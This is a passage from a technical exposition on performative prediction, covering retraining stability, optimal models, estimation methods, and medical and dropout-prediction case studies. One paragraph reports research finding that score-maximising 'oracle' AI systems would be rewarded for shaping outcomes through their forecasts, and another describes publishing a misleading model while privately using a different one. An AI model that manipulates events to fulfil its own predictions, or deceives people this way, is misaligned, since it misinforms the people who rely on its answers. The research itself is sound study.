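No single model can improve on the mixture by more than 0.00505. The builders can make this gap as small as they like by moving 0.51 closer to 0.5, but they can't eliminate it, because the second model must stay above 1/2 to produce any zeros. The mixture's loss is close to the performative optimum's and about a quarter of the loss from retraining that alternates between 0 and 1.

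Farina and Perdomo show how to find such mixtures in general, using the idea of regret from online learning. In online learning, a learner picks a model in each round and then sees a data point. After T rounds, the regret is the total loss of the models the learner used, minus the total loss of the single model that would have done best on the same data:

Regret = Σₜ Loss(zₜ, θₜ) − min over θ of Σₜ Loss(zₜ, θ).

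A no-regret algorithm keeps the average regret per round close to zero in the long run, even if an opponent chooses each data point after seeing the learner's model. Gradient descent is a no-regret algorithm for convex losses if its steps shrink at a suitable rate.

Farina and Perdomo prove that running any deterministic no-regret algorithm for T rounds and then choosing at random among the T models it produced gives an approximately stable mixture. On average, no single model improves on the mixture by more than Regret/T. The result holds for any distribution map, including one with cutoffs.

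The short proof starts from the fact that no-regret algorithms keep regret small even when an opponent chooses the data. They therefore also keep it small on the data points the builders see from a population that reacts to the deployed model. Stability, however, concerns the average loss over each distribution D(θₜ), and the builders see only one draw from each. A single draw may make the deployed model or a rival look better than it is on average. But the algorithm fixes θₜ before the draw, so each error has an expected value of zero given the earlier rounds, and the errors average out to zero over many rounds. The proof never compares the data from two different models, so it needs no limit on how much those data differ.

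Randomizing over the models from ordinary retraining would not work. In the cutoff example, retraining on the latest data alternates between 0 and 1, and a mixture of those two has a loss of 1 when the constant prediction 0.5 would have a loss of 0.25. The builders have to refit to all the data collected so far. Starting from 0, they then get:

| Deployment | Model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
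| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.571 | 0 |

The models approach the mixture described above, with half of them at 0.5 and the rest slightly higher. The gap of the mixture they form is 0.235 after 8 deployments, 0.025 after 100, and 0.003 after 1,000.

The guarantee still requires a convex loss. In their later paper, Farina and Perdomo give a problem with a non-convex loss in which some single model beats every mixture by at least 0.25, so the guarantee doesn't automatically apply to neural networks.

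The same proof also covers two situations that the basic framework leaves out. The first is memory, where the data depend on every model deployed so far. A no-regret algorithm still produces a sequence of models that no fixed model would have beaten on the data that occurred. This guarantee covers only past data, because the data may never settle into a lasting distribution.

In the second situation, several builders' models affect one another's data, as when navigation services share the same roads. If each builder runs a no-regret algorithm, the joint record of their models forms a stable mixture, in which no builder could do better by switching to a fixed model. Earlier convergence guarantees had conditions that became harder to meet as the number of builders grew. If every builder had the same ρ, then ρ times the square root of the number of builders had to be below 1, so with ρ = 0.2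 the guarantees covered at most 24 builders.

### Fewer deployments

A thousand deployments is a lot for a gap of 0.003. Farina and Perdomo observe in the later paper that a large social media platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. They therefore look for methods that need few deployments, even if each deployment requires more data.

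Their procedure deploys a model from the middle of the remaining region, estimates the average slope of the loss on the data that model produces, and uses the slope to decide which part of the region to discard. After enough cuts, it computes how often to use each of the deployed models. With one parameter, the procedure repeatedly halves the region. In the cutoff example, the builders would deploy 0.5, see the outcome 1, and discard everything lower. They would then deploy 0.75, see the outcome 0, and discard everything higher. The next model would be 0.625, and so on. The tenth model is about 0.501, and mixing it equally with 0.5 leaves a gap of 0.0005.

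For a model with d parameters and a tolerance of τ, the procedure needs roughly d × log(1/τ) deployments, while the number the no-regret method needs grows like a power of 1/τ. Farina and Perdomo also prove that when τ is below 1/d, no method can do substantially better than this procedure in the worst case. The procedure is promising for small models, but a model with a million parameters could require millions of deployments, more than any platform is likely to make.

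### What a stable mixture does not guarantee

The guarantee for a mixture is weaker than the one for a single stable model because it holds only for the pooled data. In the cutoff example, builders who separate the data by model find that the outcome was always 1 after a prediction of 0.5 and always 0 after a prediction of 0.51. Predicting 1 instead of 0.5 would therefore have had no loss on the first model's data. Neither model is close to stable alone, so if the builders stop randomizing and keep one of them, retraining will replace it. The mixture's predictions are right only on average over everyone, whereas a single stable model can be right on average for each group of people with the same features.

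Randomizing also means treating people differently by chance. Two pupils with identical records may get different predictions, and therefore different amounts of help, because the school drew different models for them. A school might reasonably refuse to randomize even if it would stop its model from changing every year.

If feedback is weak enough, the builders can avoid randomizing. Farina and Perdomo prove that when ρ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in a mixture from the later procedure gives a single model that is approximately stable. This holds even at ρ = 1, where ordinary retraining can fail. Averaging doesn't work in the cutoff example, because the average of 0.5 and 0.501 is above 1/2 and so produces only zeros. Mixtures are therefore most useful when single stable models don't exist or are hard to find, and in those cases the builders have to keep randomizing.

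### Penalties under strong feedback

Builders who want a single model can instead change the loss. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies what happens when they add a penalty on large predictions. His main example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and gives more prominence to videos with high predictions. Suppose the average watch time of a video is

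s + b × prediction,

where s is a signal that doesn't depend on the model, such as the video's quality, and b is the feedback strength. Under squared loss, retraining replaces a prediction f by s + bf. This converges only if b lies between −1 and 1. If the builders add a penalty of δ times the squared prediction to the loss, retraining gives

(s + bf)/(1 + δ)

instead. Each round now multiplies the distance from the fixed point by b/(1 + δ), so retraining converges whenever the size of b is below 1 + δ. The limit is s/(1 + δ − b), while the stable prediction for the loss without a penalty is s/(1 − b).

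Take b = 1.5 and δ = 1, and measure watch time in minutes above or below that of an average video. For a video with s = 1, starting from a prediction of 0, the two procedures give:

| Round of retraining | Prediction without a penalty | Prediction with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 4.75 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 8.13 | 1.37 |
| Limit | none | 2.00 |

With the penalty, predictions converge to 2s. Without it, the stable prediction is −2s, so the platform ranks its best videos last even though every prediction is correct. The platform predicts that people will watch the good video for two minutes less than average, so it hides the video. Hiding it reduces watch time by 1.5 × 2 = 3 minutes and its quality adds only 1 minute, so people watch it for two minutes less than average, as predicted.

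The penalized model ranks the videos in order of quality, which is what Hardt means by recovering the "direction" of the stable signal. But its predictions are too small. When the platform predicts 2 extra minutes, people watch for 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4 extra minutes. A refit without the penalty would move the prediction from 2 to 4, so the model isn't stable for the original loss. Its squared error is also higher than that of the prediction −2s, which has no systematic error. The penalty is therefore more useful to a platform that wants a sensible ranking than to one that wants accurate watch times.

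Anagnostides and colleagues warn that regularization can remove the equilibria the builders were looking for, and this is a concrete case. If b is below 1, the two limits have the same sign, and the penalty only shrinks the predictions. If b is exactly 1, no stable prediction exists without the penalty. Builders who know b can convert one limit into the other, and Hardt shows that they can recover b from two rounds of retraining. He also applies the approach to language models retrained on generated text.

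Hardt's result drops one of the usual restrictions by letting the model change which videos people come across in almost any way, as long as every kind of video still turns up. This is possible because the refit treats each kind separately. But the result assumes that watch time changes linearly with the prediction, however extreme the prediction is. A feedback strength above 1 can't continue indefinitely when the outcome is bounded, as a default rate is.

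Recovering the right ranking also requires the feedback to be equally strong for all videos. Hardt allows b to vary, and retraining still converges if δ is large enough, but each video's prediction then depends on its own b. With δ = 1, a video with s = 1 and b = 0.5 gets a prediction of 0.67, while a worse video with s = 0.8 and b = 1.5 gets 1.6. The platform ranks the worse video first because its audience responds more strongly to being shown it.

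## How far a stable model can be from the best one, and how to find out

Perdomo and colleagues gave a reassuring answer to how far apart stable and optimal models can be. Suppose the loss is strongly convex with constant γ, the distribution map has sensitivity ε, and the loss of any model changes by at most L when a data point moves by one unit. Then every stable model and every optimal model satisfy

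‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ.

The proof compares the optimal model's extra loss on the data the stable model produces with the most it can reduce its loss by changing that data through its own deployment. Let d be the distance between the two models.

1. The stable model has the lowest risk on its own data, and strong convexity makes the risk rise at least quadratically away from it. On these data, θ_PO is therefore worse by at least (γ/2)d².
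2. Deploying θ_PO instead of θ_PS moves the data by at most εd, so steering can lower the risk of θ_PO by at most Lεd.
3. The performative risk of θ_PO is no higher than that of θ_PS, so the gain must cover the disadvantage. Hence (γ/2)d² ≤ Lεd, and dividing by (γ/2)d gives the bound.

The same steps limit the difference in performative risk to Lεd − (γ/2)d², which is never more than L²ε²/(2γ).

For the toy bank, ε = 0.25 and γ = 2. Changing an outcome from 0 to 1 changes the squared loss by |1 − 2p|, which is at most 1, so L = 1. The bound puts the optimal prediction within 0.25 of the stable one, and the actual distance is 0.267 − 0.15 = 0.117. The performative risks can differ by at most 0.0156, and the actual difference is 0.0068. But for the bank with two correct predictions, ε and the bound are both 1.35. That bound is useless because two predictions between 0 and 1 can't be more than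 1 apart.

### A stable model that is the worst one available

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic reply in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that L is often too large for the bound to mean anything. In their example, each model θ makes all the data appear at a single point, z = εθ, and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². Let β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, and let θ range from −10 to 10. The performative risk is then

PR(θ) = −0.75θ² + 0.5θ² = −0.25θ².

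The best models are −10 and 10, with a risk of −25, and the worst is 0, with a risk of 0. On fixed data at z, the loss is lowest at θ = z, so retraining replaces θ with 0.75θ. It meets the contraction condition, since ρ = 0.75, and converges to the only stable model, which is 0. Starting from one of the two best models:

| Round | Deployed model | Its performative risk | Risk of the refitted model on the same data |
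|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −25.0 | −28.1 |
| 2 | 7.5 | −14.1 | −15.8 |
| 3 | 5.63 | −7.9 | −8.9 |
| 4 | 4.22 | −4.4 | −5.0 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every refit looks like an improvement on the data the builders have, and every deployment makes their loss worse.

The distance bound is true here, but it doesn't rule out any model in the class. The loss of model θ changes by |θ| when z moves by one unit, so L = 10 and the bound is 2 × 10 × 0.75 = 15, while no model in the class is more than 10 away from the stable one. Widening the class doesn't help, because L grows with it. The bound on the difference in risk is 28.1, which also exceeds the risk's whole range of 25.

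Rewriting the loss shows what goes wrong:

−θz + θ²/2 = (θ − z)²/2 − z²/2.

The first term is ordinary squared error. The second depends only on the data and rewards data far from zero. When the builders refit, z is fixed and the second term is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect retraining. With squared error alone, retraining would take the same path to 0, and 0 would be the optimum. A term that depends only on the data can therefore turn the best model into the worst without changing retraining. The example is artificial, but a video platform has such a term in its objective if it wants people to watch more, as well as to predict how much they watch.

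Retraining can also pass the optimum on the way to a stable model. Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Decoupled Risk Landscape in Performative Prediction*, plot this for a problem with the loss θz, where the average data point rises with θ. If that average is 0.5 + θ, small gradient steps from θ = 0 lower the performative risk from 0 to −0.0625 at θ = −0.25. Further steps raise it back to 0 at the stable model, θ = −0.5. Builders who had recorded the loss of each deployed model would notice the rise and could return to an earlier model. So the easiest way to look for a better model is to check the records of past deployments before trying new ones.

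### When improving step by step is enough

For other values of ε, the performative risk in the example of Miller and colleagues is (0.5 − ε)θ². The stable model is optimal if ε is below 0.5 and the worst model if ε is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, all models are equally good. Retraining converges to the stable model for every ε below 1, so it converges to the worst model when ε is between 0.5 and 1.

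The value 0.5 is γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining to converge. Miller and colleagues prove that the performative risk is convex up to this threshold if a condition called mixture dominance also holds. It requires that any fixed model have no higher risk on the data produced by deploying a model halfway between two others than on an equal mixture of the data those two produce. The same must hold for other points in between, with the mixture weighted to match. The coin meets this condition with equality, because its outcome probabilities change linearly with θ.

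With one parameter, the threshold follows from adding three contributions to the curvature of PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)). The predictions contribute at least γ, and the data contribute at least zero, by mixture dominance. The third contribution comes from their interaction, because changing the data changes the slope of the loss. This interaction counts twice, since θ affects both the predictions and the data, and each time it lowers the curvature by at most εβ. The total is at least γ − 2εβ. Retraining involves the interaction only once, so it tolerates feedback twice as strong. For the coin, γ = β = 2, so the curvature is 2 − 4b, or 1.2 when b = 0.2.

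When the performative risk is convex, builders who keep making small improvements will eventually reach the optimum.

Meeting the threshold guarantees that the performative risk is convex, but the risk can be convex without it. When the outcome was always 1 + 1.5θ, retraining diverged, but the performative risk is (1 + 0.5θ)², which is convex and has its minimum at the stable prediction, −2. Miller and colleagues describe an election forecast that shifts the result when it predicts a large margin. If the shift is linear in the model's parameters, the performative risk is convex under squared or absolute loss, however large the shift is.

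Convexity makes the optimum easier to find, but it doesn't bring stable models closer to it. In another of their examples, if the builders deploy θ, the average outcome for a person with feature x is θx, and the outcomes vary more when θ is larger. Every model is then stable, since each predicts the average it causes, and the performative risk is convex with its minimum at θ = 0. In this case, a model's stability gives no information about its risk.

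### Trying nearby models

To improve on a stable model, builders need to know how the performative risk changes with θ, which they can't work out from the present data. Derivative-free methods estimate the slope by deploying slightly different models and comparing their losses.

To find out how to improve on the stable coin model, θ = 0.25, the builders could deploy models with θ = 0.24 and θ = 0.26, which have performative risks of 0.18856 and 0.18656. Dividing the difference by 0.02 gives a slope of −0.1, so they should raise θ to lower the risk. However, the loss varies much more from one flip to the next than the average loss does between the two models, so they would need about 94,000 outcomes from each model before the difference was twice its standard error. If they deployed 0.15 and 0.35 instead, about 1,000 outcomes from each would be enough. But the model at 0.15 has a performative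 risk of 0.2035, so people would get noticeably worse predictions from it during the trial.

The number of samples needed also rises with the number of parameters. In a method that Miller and colleagues test, the builders move the model in a random direction at each step and use the resulting loss to estimate the slope in all directions at once. For a model with d parameters, the number of samples such methods need to get within Δ of the lowest performative risk grows roughly as d²/Δ². With ten parameters and Δ = 0.01, that is a million samples, ignoring constants.

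Small steps can also lead to the wrong minimum when the performative risk isn't convex. A bank starting at the stable prediction of 0.941 would end up at 0.986 and never find the equally low loss at 0.014, where far fewer borrowers default.

### Ruling out models without deploying them

Deciding when to try something new and when to stick with what works is called a bandit problem, after the slot machines nicknamed "one-armed bandits". A gambler who pulls one arm learns only what that arm pays, but someone who deploys a model sees the whole distribution of data that results and can compute any other model's loss on it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method by Jagadeesan and colleagues that uses this extra information.

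If the builders know L and ε, the data from a deployed model θ limit the performative risk of any other model θ′:

PR(θ′) ≥ Risk(θ′, D(θ)) − Lε‖θ′ − θ‖.

The right-hand side is the risk of θ′ on the present data, minus the most that steering could reduce it. If this is higher than the performative risk of a model they have already deployed, they can discard θ′ without deploying it. A similar upper bound adds the last term instead of subtracting it.

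When the toy bank deploys its stable prediction, 4/15 (about 0.267), another prediction p has a risk of 0.1956 + (p − 0.267)² on the resulting data. Steering could lower this risk by at most 0.25 times p's distance from 0.267. The bank can therefore discard every prediction more than 0.25 away, which leaves the range from 0.017 to 0.517. The same 0.25 appears in the distance bound because both calculations compare a quadratic disadvantage with a linear gain. If the bank then deploys 0.15, the combined data leave the ranges from 0.075 to 0.236 and from 0.298 to 0.486.

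The weakness of this method is that the bank needs a value for ε, which it cannot learn from the data of a single deployment. If it wrongly assumed that ε was 0.05, it would rule out every prediction more than 0.05 from its stable one, including the optimum, while a safe but very large value might not let it rule out anything. This kind of exploration also becomes very slow when feedback is strong. Lin and Zrnic (2024) report in *Plug-in Performative Optimization* that the method's excess risk falls like n^(−1/(d+1)) for n samples and d parameters. With ten parameters, halving the excess risk would take about 2,000 times as many samples.

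### Fitting a model of the reaction

Builders can learn much faster if they assume a form for the distribution map. They deploy various models, use the results to estimate how the data depend on the deployed model, and search for the model that would have the lowest performative risk if the estimate were correct. The search runs on a computer, so it needs no further deployments.

Miller and colleagues analyse this approach for data of the form z = z₀ + Mθ, where z₀ is the data without feedback and the matrix M describes the reaction. The builders deploy random models and estimate M by ordinary regression, then deploy the model θ = 0 to collect samples of z₀. They can then simulate the data any model would produce. When the data have about as many dimensions as the model, the number of samples needed to get within Δ of the optimum grows like d/Δ instead of d²/Δ². In the example above, it falls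 from a million to a thousand. But the analysis assumes a fresh random model for each sample used to estimate M, which would be awkward for a bank or a hospital.

Miller and colleagues compared the methods on the same credit-scoring simulator as Perdomo and colleagues. With a weak reaction (ε = 0.0001), the method that fits a model of the reaction converged after a few thousand samples, while the derivative-free method had not fully converged after a million. Both achieved higher accuracy than two forms of retraining. With a very strong reaction (ε = 100), the fitted model lost only a little accuracy, but the researchers could not get the derivative-free method to work despite extensive tuning. The fitted model had an advantage, though, because the simulated applicants shifted their features in proportion to θ, exactly as the method assumed.

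Real people will not react exactly as any simple model predicts, and Lin and Zrnic ask what happens when the assumed form is wrong. They prove that the excess performative risk is at most

2 × (misspecification error + statistical error).

The misspecification error is the largest difference, over all models in the class, between the true performative risk and the risk under the best-fitting reaction of the assumed form. More data cannot reduce it. The statistical error comes from the limited sample and typically shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the sample size, regardless of how many parameters the predictive model has.

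They illustrate this with a different coin, which has no feature. The builders predict the probability of heads, θ, and the true probability is 0.5 + μθ + ηθ². The builders assume that it is 0.5 + cθ and estimate c by deploying values of θ spread evenly between 0 and 1. With unlimited data they get c = μ + 0.75η. Let μ = 0.1 and η = 0.3, so that c = 0.325:

| Prediction | θ | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|
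| Stable | 0.736 | 0.194 |
| Best under the wrong model | 0.964 | 0.117 |
| Optimal | 1.000 | 0.100 |

Even with the wrong formula, the builders close about four fifths of the gap between the stable prediction and the optimal one. Their misspecification error is 0.075, so the theorem guarantees only that the excess risk is at most 0.15, while the actual excess risk is 0.017. Similarly, if 5% of a population reacts arbitrarily and the loss lies between 0 and 1, the bound on excess risk is 0.2. A cautious bank would rarely find such a guarantee persuasive, even if the method usually does much better.

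Assumptions about how people respond can also harm the people who receive the predictions. A common assumption is that everyone knows the model and changes their features whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report work showing that it predicts sharp, often unrealistic jumps in behaviour. The decision rules optimal under this assumption also impose the greatest burden on the population, compared with those from a broad class of alternative assumptions. Some of this might be avoidable, because builders don't always need to know the full response. Kim and Perdomo showed that, with data from randomized predictions, a fairly simple model of how outcomes respond can be enough to find the optimum for a family of losses.

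### Two rounds of retraining as an experiment

Ordinary retraining deploys different models, so it can reveal the feedback strength without a separate experiment. Hardt shows how to calculate it when the average outcome is a fixed signal plus b times the prediction. The coin has this form, and retraining from 0.2 gave 0.24 and then 0.248. Each refitted value is μ + b × (the deployed value), so

0.24 = μ + 0.2b and 0.248 = μ + 0.24b.

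Subtracting the first equation from the second removes μ:

b = (0.248 − 0.24)/(0.24 − 0.2) = 0.008/0.04 = 0.2.

It follows that μ = 0.24 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.2. The builders can now go straight to the stable model, μ/(1 − b) = 0.25, without retraining again. Hardt's result covers only the stable model, but for the coin, μ and b also give the optimum, μ/(1 − 2b) = 1/3. Two deployments are therefore enough to find the optimum, which retraining would never reach. This method works even when retraining doesn't converge.

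The formula for b works only if the builders deploy different models. If they stay at 0.25, refitting returns 0.25 and the formula becomes 0/0. If they instead deploy 0.3 and the refit gives 0.26, then b = (0.26 − 0.25)/(0.3 − 0.25) = 0.2, as before. Builders who retrain until the model stops changing, and keep no records of the earlier rounds, therefore lose the evidence they would need to improve on the stable model.

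The effects of small moves are hard to measure. To estimate b with a standard error of 0.1 from deployments of 0.2 and 0.24, the builders would need about 24,000 outcomes from each. Deploying 0 and 0.5 would require only about 150 each, but the model at 0.5 predicts every flip with certainty. An error in b can also lead the builders to a model worse than the stable one. If they estimated b as 0.3, they would infer that μ = 0.18 and that the optimum was 0.45, which has a performative risk of 0.1915, compared with 0.1875 for the stable model. If they estimated b as 0.1, they would choose 0.275 and get 0.1854, a small improvement. When the estimate is uncertain, it therefore seems wise to move only part of the way towards the estimated optimum.

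The calculation also assumes that nothing else changed between the two deployments. Suppose μ had risen from 0.2 to 0.208 for unrelated reasons. The second refit would be 0.256 instead of 0.248, and the formula would give b = 0.4, twice the true value. The estimated optimum would be 0.8, which means predicting a "probability" of 130%. The builders would notice this error, but a smaller drift could mislead them without producing an impossible probability. Hardt notes that if the signal or the feedback drifts, the differences between rounds no longer isolate the feedback strength without further assumptions. Builders could avoid this by running two models at the same time on randomly chosen groups, as long as the groups don't affect each other.

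### Which model should builders want?

The case for optimality is that performative risk is the loss builders actually incur. This is most convincing when the model's output is a decision and the loss is measured in money. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues discuss a company whose sales fall as it raises its price. Suppose it sells 100 − 10p units at a price of p, up to a maximum price of 9. Revenue is highest at p = 5, where it is 250. But a company that treats its current sales as fixed will always conclude that a higher price would earn more. Its only stable price is therefore 9, which brings in 90, and stability is no reason to prefer it.

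Miller and colleagues also object that stability is an empty guarantee when predictions are self-fulfilling. For example, telling a pupil that she will probably do badly in an exam may discourage her from studying. If she then does badly, the prediction passes any test of stability. Minimizing prediction error wouldn't necessarily help her either, because her failure can be as easy to predict as her success.

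Supporters of stability can reply that builders can check for it with the data they have, and that in an unrestricted class under squared loss, people can rely on a stable model's predictions. An optimal model may give up some of this accuracy to make outcomes more predictable. In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, outcomes always average 10, but their standard deviation equals the prediction. The stable prediction is 10, while the optimal prediction under squared loss is 5, because a lower prediction makes the outcomes less spread out. Predicting 5 halves the loss, but it would mislead anyone who took it as an estimate of the average, which is twice as high.

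Oesterheld and colleagues measured how large such errors can be when an expert maximizes a quadratic score. For two outcomes, if the true probability changes by α for each unit change in the reported probability, the optimal report can be wrong by up to α/2, and their simulations found errors this large for α up to 0.5. With α = 0.2, the error can reach 10 percentage points. They also simulated 948 random cases with five outcomes, in which the average distance between the reported and actual probabilities was 0.1. In these toy settings, a fairly modest influence on events can produce a substantial error.

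They then showed that, for two outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the error in optimal reports as small as desired if the expert's influence has a known limit. But any rule this accurate must penalize the same mistake much more heavily at some probabilities than at others. If α is at most 0.5 and the reported and actual distributions may differ by at most 0.01, their rule penalizes a small error at a probability of 2/3 about 360 times as heavily as one at 1/2. When there are several accurate reports, the expert also still has an incentive to choose the one that makes an event most likely, or the one that makes it least likely. For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can remove the error from optimal reports, although stable reports avoid it.

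Oesterheld and colleagues were partly concerned with proposed "oracle" AI systems, which would only answer questions and make forecasts. Training an oracle to maximize its score would reward it for influencing the world through its answers. If training instead treats the outcome probabilities as fixed at each step, the oracle can still reach a self-fulfilling forecast, but which one depends on accidents such as where training started. The researchers consider this safer than having a capable system choose the forecast that scores best.

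The effect of optimizing on outcomes depends on the direction of the feedback, as Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*. In their model, the event's chance without feedback is 1/2 + s. When the builders predict 1/2 + θ, it becomes 1/2 + αθ + (1 − |α|)s. Suppose the chance would be 70% without feedback, and the builders either fit their prediction once to old data, retrain until it is stable, or minimize the performative risk:

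| Feedback | Method | Predicted chance | Actual chance | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (α = 0.2) | One fit to old data | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0.2100 |
| | Stable | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0.2100 |
| | Optimal | 76.7% | 71.3% | 0.2073 |
| Negative (α = −0.2) | One fit to old data | 70.0% | 62.0% | 0.2420 |
| | Stable | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.2322 |
| | Optimal | 61.4% | 63.7% | 0.2317 |

With positive feedback, the optimal prediction is the only one of the three that is wrong and the only one that changes the outcome. With negative feedback, it changes the outcome least. In this setting, the criticism that minimizing performative risk means more steering therefore holds only for positive feedback. The stable prediction is the only one that is accurate in both cases.

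Stronger positive feedback makes the optimal prediction much more extreme. Tsoy and colleagues find that once α reaches 0.5, the optimal prediction is always 0% or 100%. Suppose a drug would cure 51% of patients, and confidence in it helps them recover, as in the placebo effect. With α = 0.5, the optimal announcement is that the drug always works, and 75.5% of patients would then recover. If the drug would cure only 49%, the optimal announcement is that it never works, and 24.5% would recover. Either way, the loss would be 0.245, compared with 0.2499 for the accurate stable prediction. Exaggerating this much would reduce the loss by only 0.0049, and a difference of two percentage points in the drug's effectiveness would determine the direction of the exaggeration.

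Aiming for a low loss can also encourage deception. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues consider an institution that shows people one model and uses another. In the original coin example, the builders could publish θ = 0.5, which predicts outcomes with certainty, and privately use 0.3. When X = +1, the outcome would then occur 80% of the time, as the private model predicts. Their loss would be 0.16, below the performative optimum's 0.1833, but everyone who relied on the published model would be misinformed.

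Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about what the loss includes. Revenue already measures what the shop cares about, so the shop should optimize it. The drug company's squared error doesn't count patients' recovery or doctors' need for an honest figure to compare treatments. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the loss has to balance accuracy against a model's effects on the people it concerns. If builders can't write those effects into the loss, a low performative risk is weak evidence that they have chosen a good model. People can at least learn from an accurate stable prediction what will happen if they act on it, though this is also true for the bank's borrowers at 0.941.

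## Evidence from predictors in use

Researchers studying a real predictor have no formula for the data that each model would produce. To show that the predictor has reached a stable point through its own influence, they need evidence that its predictions change outcomes, that the changed data favour the model, and that refitting no longer alters it. Most field studies address only whether predictions change outcomes, and some leave even that uncertain.

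### When a harmful model looks accurate

Doctors often use predictions to decide whom to treat. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a model used this way can harm patients while appearing to work well. In their hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer but wants to reduce overtreatment. It decides to treat only those likely to live longest, and it predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But they were the ones who benefited from radiotherapy, because fast-growing tumours respond better to it.

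The hospital then checks the model's discrimination, or how well it separates survivors from those who die. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The survival rates below are hypothetical, with equal numbers of patients in the two groups.

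| | Survival, slow-growing tumours | Survival, fast-growing tumours | Survival, all patients | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone treated | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.60 |
| After: only slow-growing tumours treated | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0.71 |

The AUC rises because all the extra deaths occur among patients the model had already ranked lower. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if the treatment never lowers anyone's chance of survival, and the hospital treats only patients with good predictions, the AUC can't fall when the hospital starts using the model. The AUC would also rise if the hospital had previously treated nobody and now helped the patients with better prospects live longer, so a rise can accompany either harm or benefit.

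A model's AUC can fall because the model is helping patients. Suppose that, without treatment, 30% of high-risk patients and 10% of low-risk patients have heart attacks. If doctors give the high-risk patients a preventive drug that halves their rate to 15%, the AUC drops from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' rates are now closer. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it even though it had helped prevent heart attacks.

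These proofs assume that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature and that the hospital previously treated either everyone or nobody. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' simulations, harmful models sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects. They used no patient data, so their work shows that this kind of harm can go unnoticed but doesn't measure how often it happens. They do mention that doctors use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer partly to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook, a practice that carries this risk.

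### Calibration before and after deployment

A model is calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients to whom it gives a 40% chance of survival survive. The cancer model's predictions of 60% and 40% matched the survival rates in the hospital's old records, so it was calibrated on them. After deployment, only 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive, so the model is no longer calibrated. The hospital could detect that something had changed by checking calibration. But the model would also be miscalibrated if the new policy had saved lives, so the hospital couldn't use miscalibration alone to decide whether to keep it.

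If a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that it was useless for deciding on treatment. In their setting, the argument is short:

1. The model gives the two groups different predictions, since otherwise the hospital would treat them alike. Calibration before deployment means that each prediction equals that group's old survival rate.
2. Calibration after deployment means that each prediction also equals the group's new survival rate.
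3. Neither group's survival rate has therefore changed.
4. If the hospital changed a group's treatment, the treatment must make no difference to that group's survival.

This result is harder to apply to models with many features. Patients with the same prediction may then differ in other ways, and a new policy could help some of them and harm others while their average survival stayed the same. The model would remain calibrated even though it had changed many patients' outcomes.

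Retraining can hide the harm further. If the hospital refits the cancer model to its new records, the predictions become 60% and 20%. Treatment decisions stay the same, so the data do too, and the model is performatively stable. It is perfectly calibrated on those data, and its squared loss has fallen from 0.24 to 0.20, while overall survival has fallen from 50% to 40%. The refitted model still doesn't count as harmless under the theorem, because it would fail a calibration check on the old records, where 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours survived. The hospital could run that check only if it had kept those records.

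Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a similar sequence. Their hypothetical hospital offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the hospital withholds ECMO and the patient dies. After several years of such decisions, retraining lowers the prediction for similar patients to 0%. If ECMO had meanwhile improved enough to save them, the hospital's data wouldn't show it.

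Predictions can also affect what doctors learn without changing who dies. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes transformative prophecies, which change the outcome to match the prediction, from operative ones, which change only how the outcome comes about. In an operative prophecy, for example, a patient who would have died anyway may die because doctors stopped treatment. That patient's records look the same as those of someone whom treatment would have saved.

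*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* discusses one remedy: giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. This would help, but doctors probably had reasons for making those exceptions. If they treated the patients who looked strongest, the survival rate in this group would overstate what treatment could do for other patients with poor predictions.

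These medical papers explain how predictions could change outcomes and how the changed data could then confirm the model, but none measures either effect in a hospital.

### Dropout predictions in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. It used more than 40 features to predict whether middle school students would graduate from high school on time, and schools could look up the results online. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied the system with data on over 200,000 students from 2013 to 2021. The predictions sorted students well. Nearly 97% of those the system called low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those it called high-risk.

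To find out whether the predictions also changed graduation rates, the researchers used a regression discontinuity design, comparing pupils just on either side of the cutoffs between the system's risk categories. If nothing else changes abruptly at a cutoff, a jump in the graduation rate there must come from the category.

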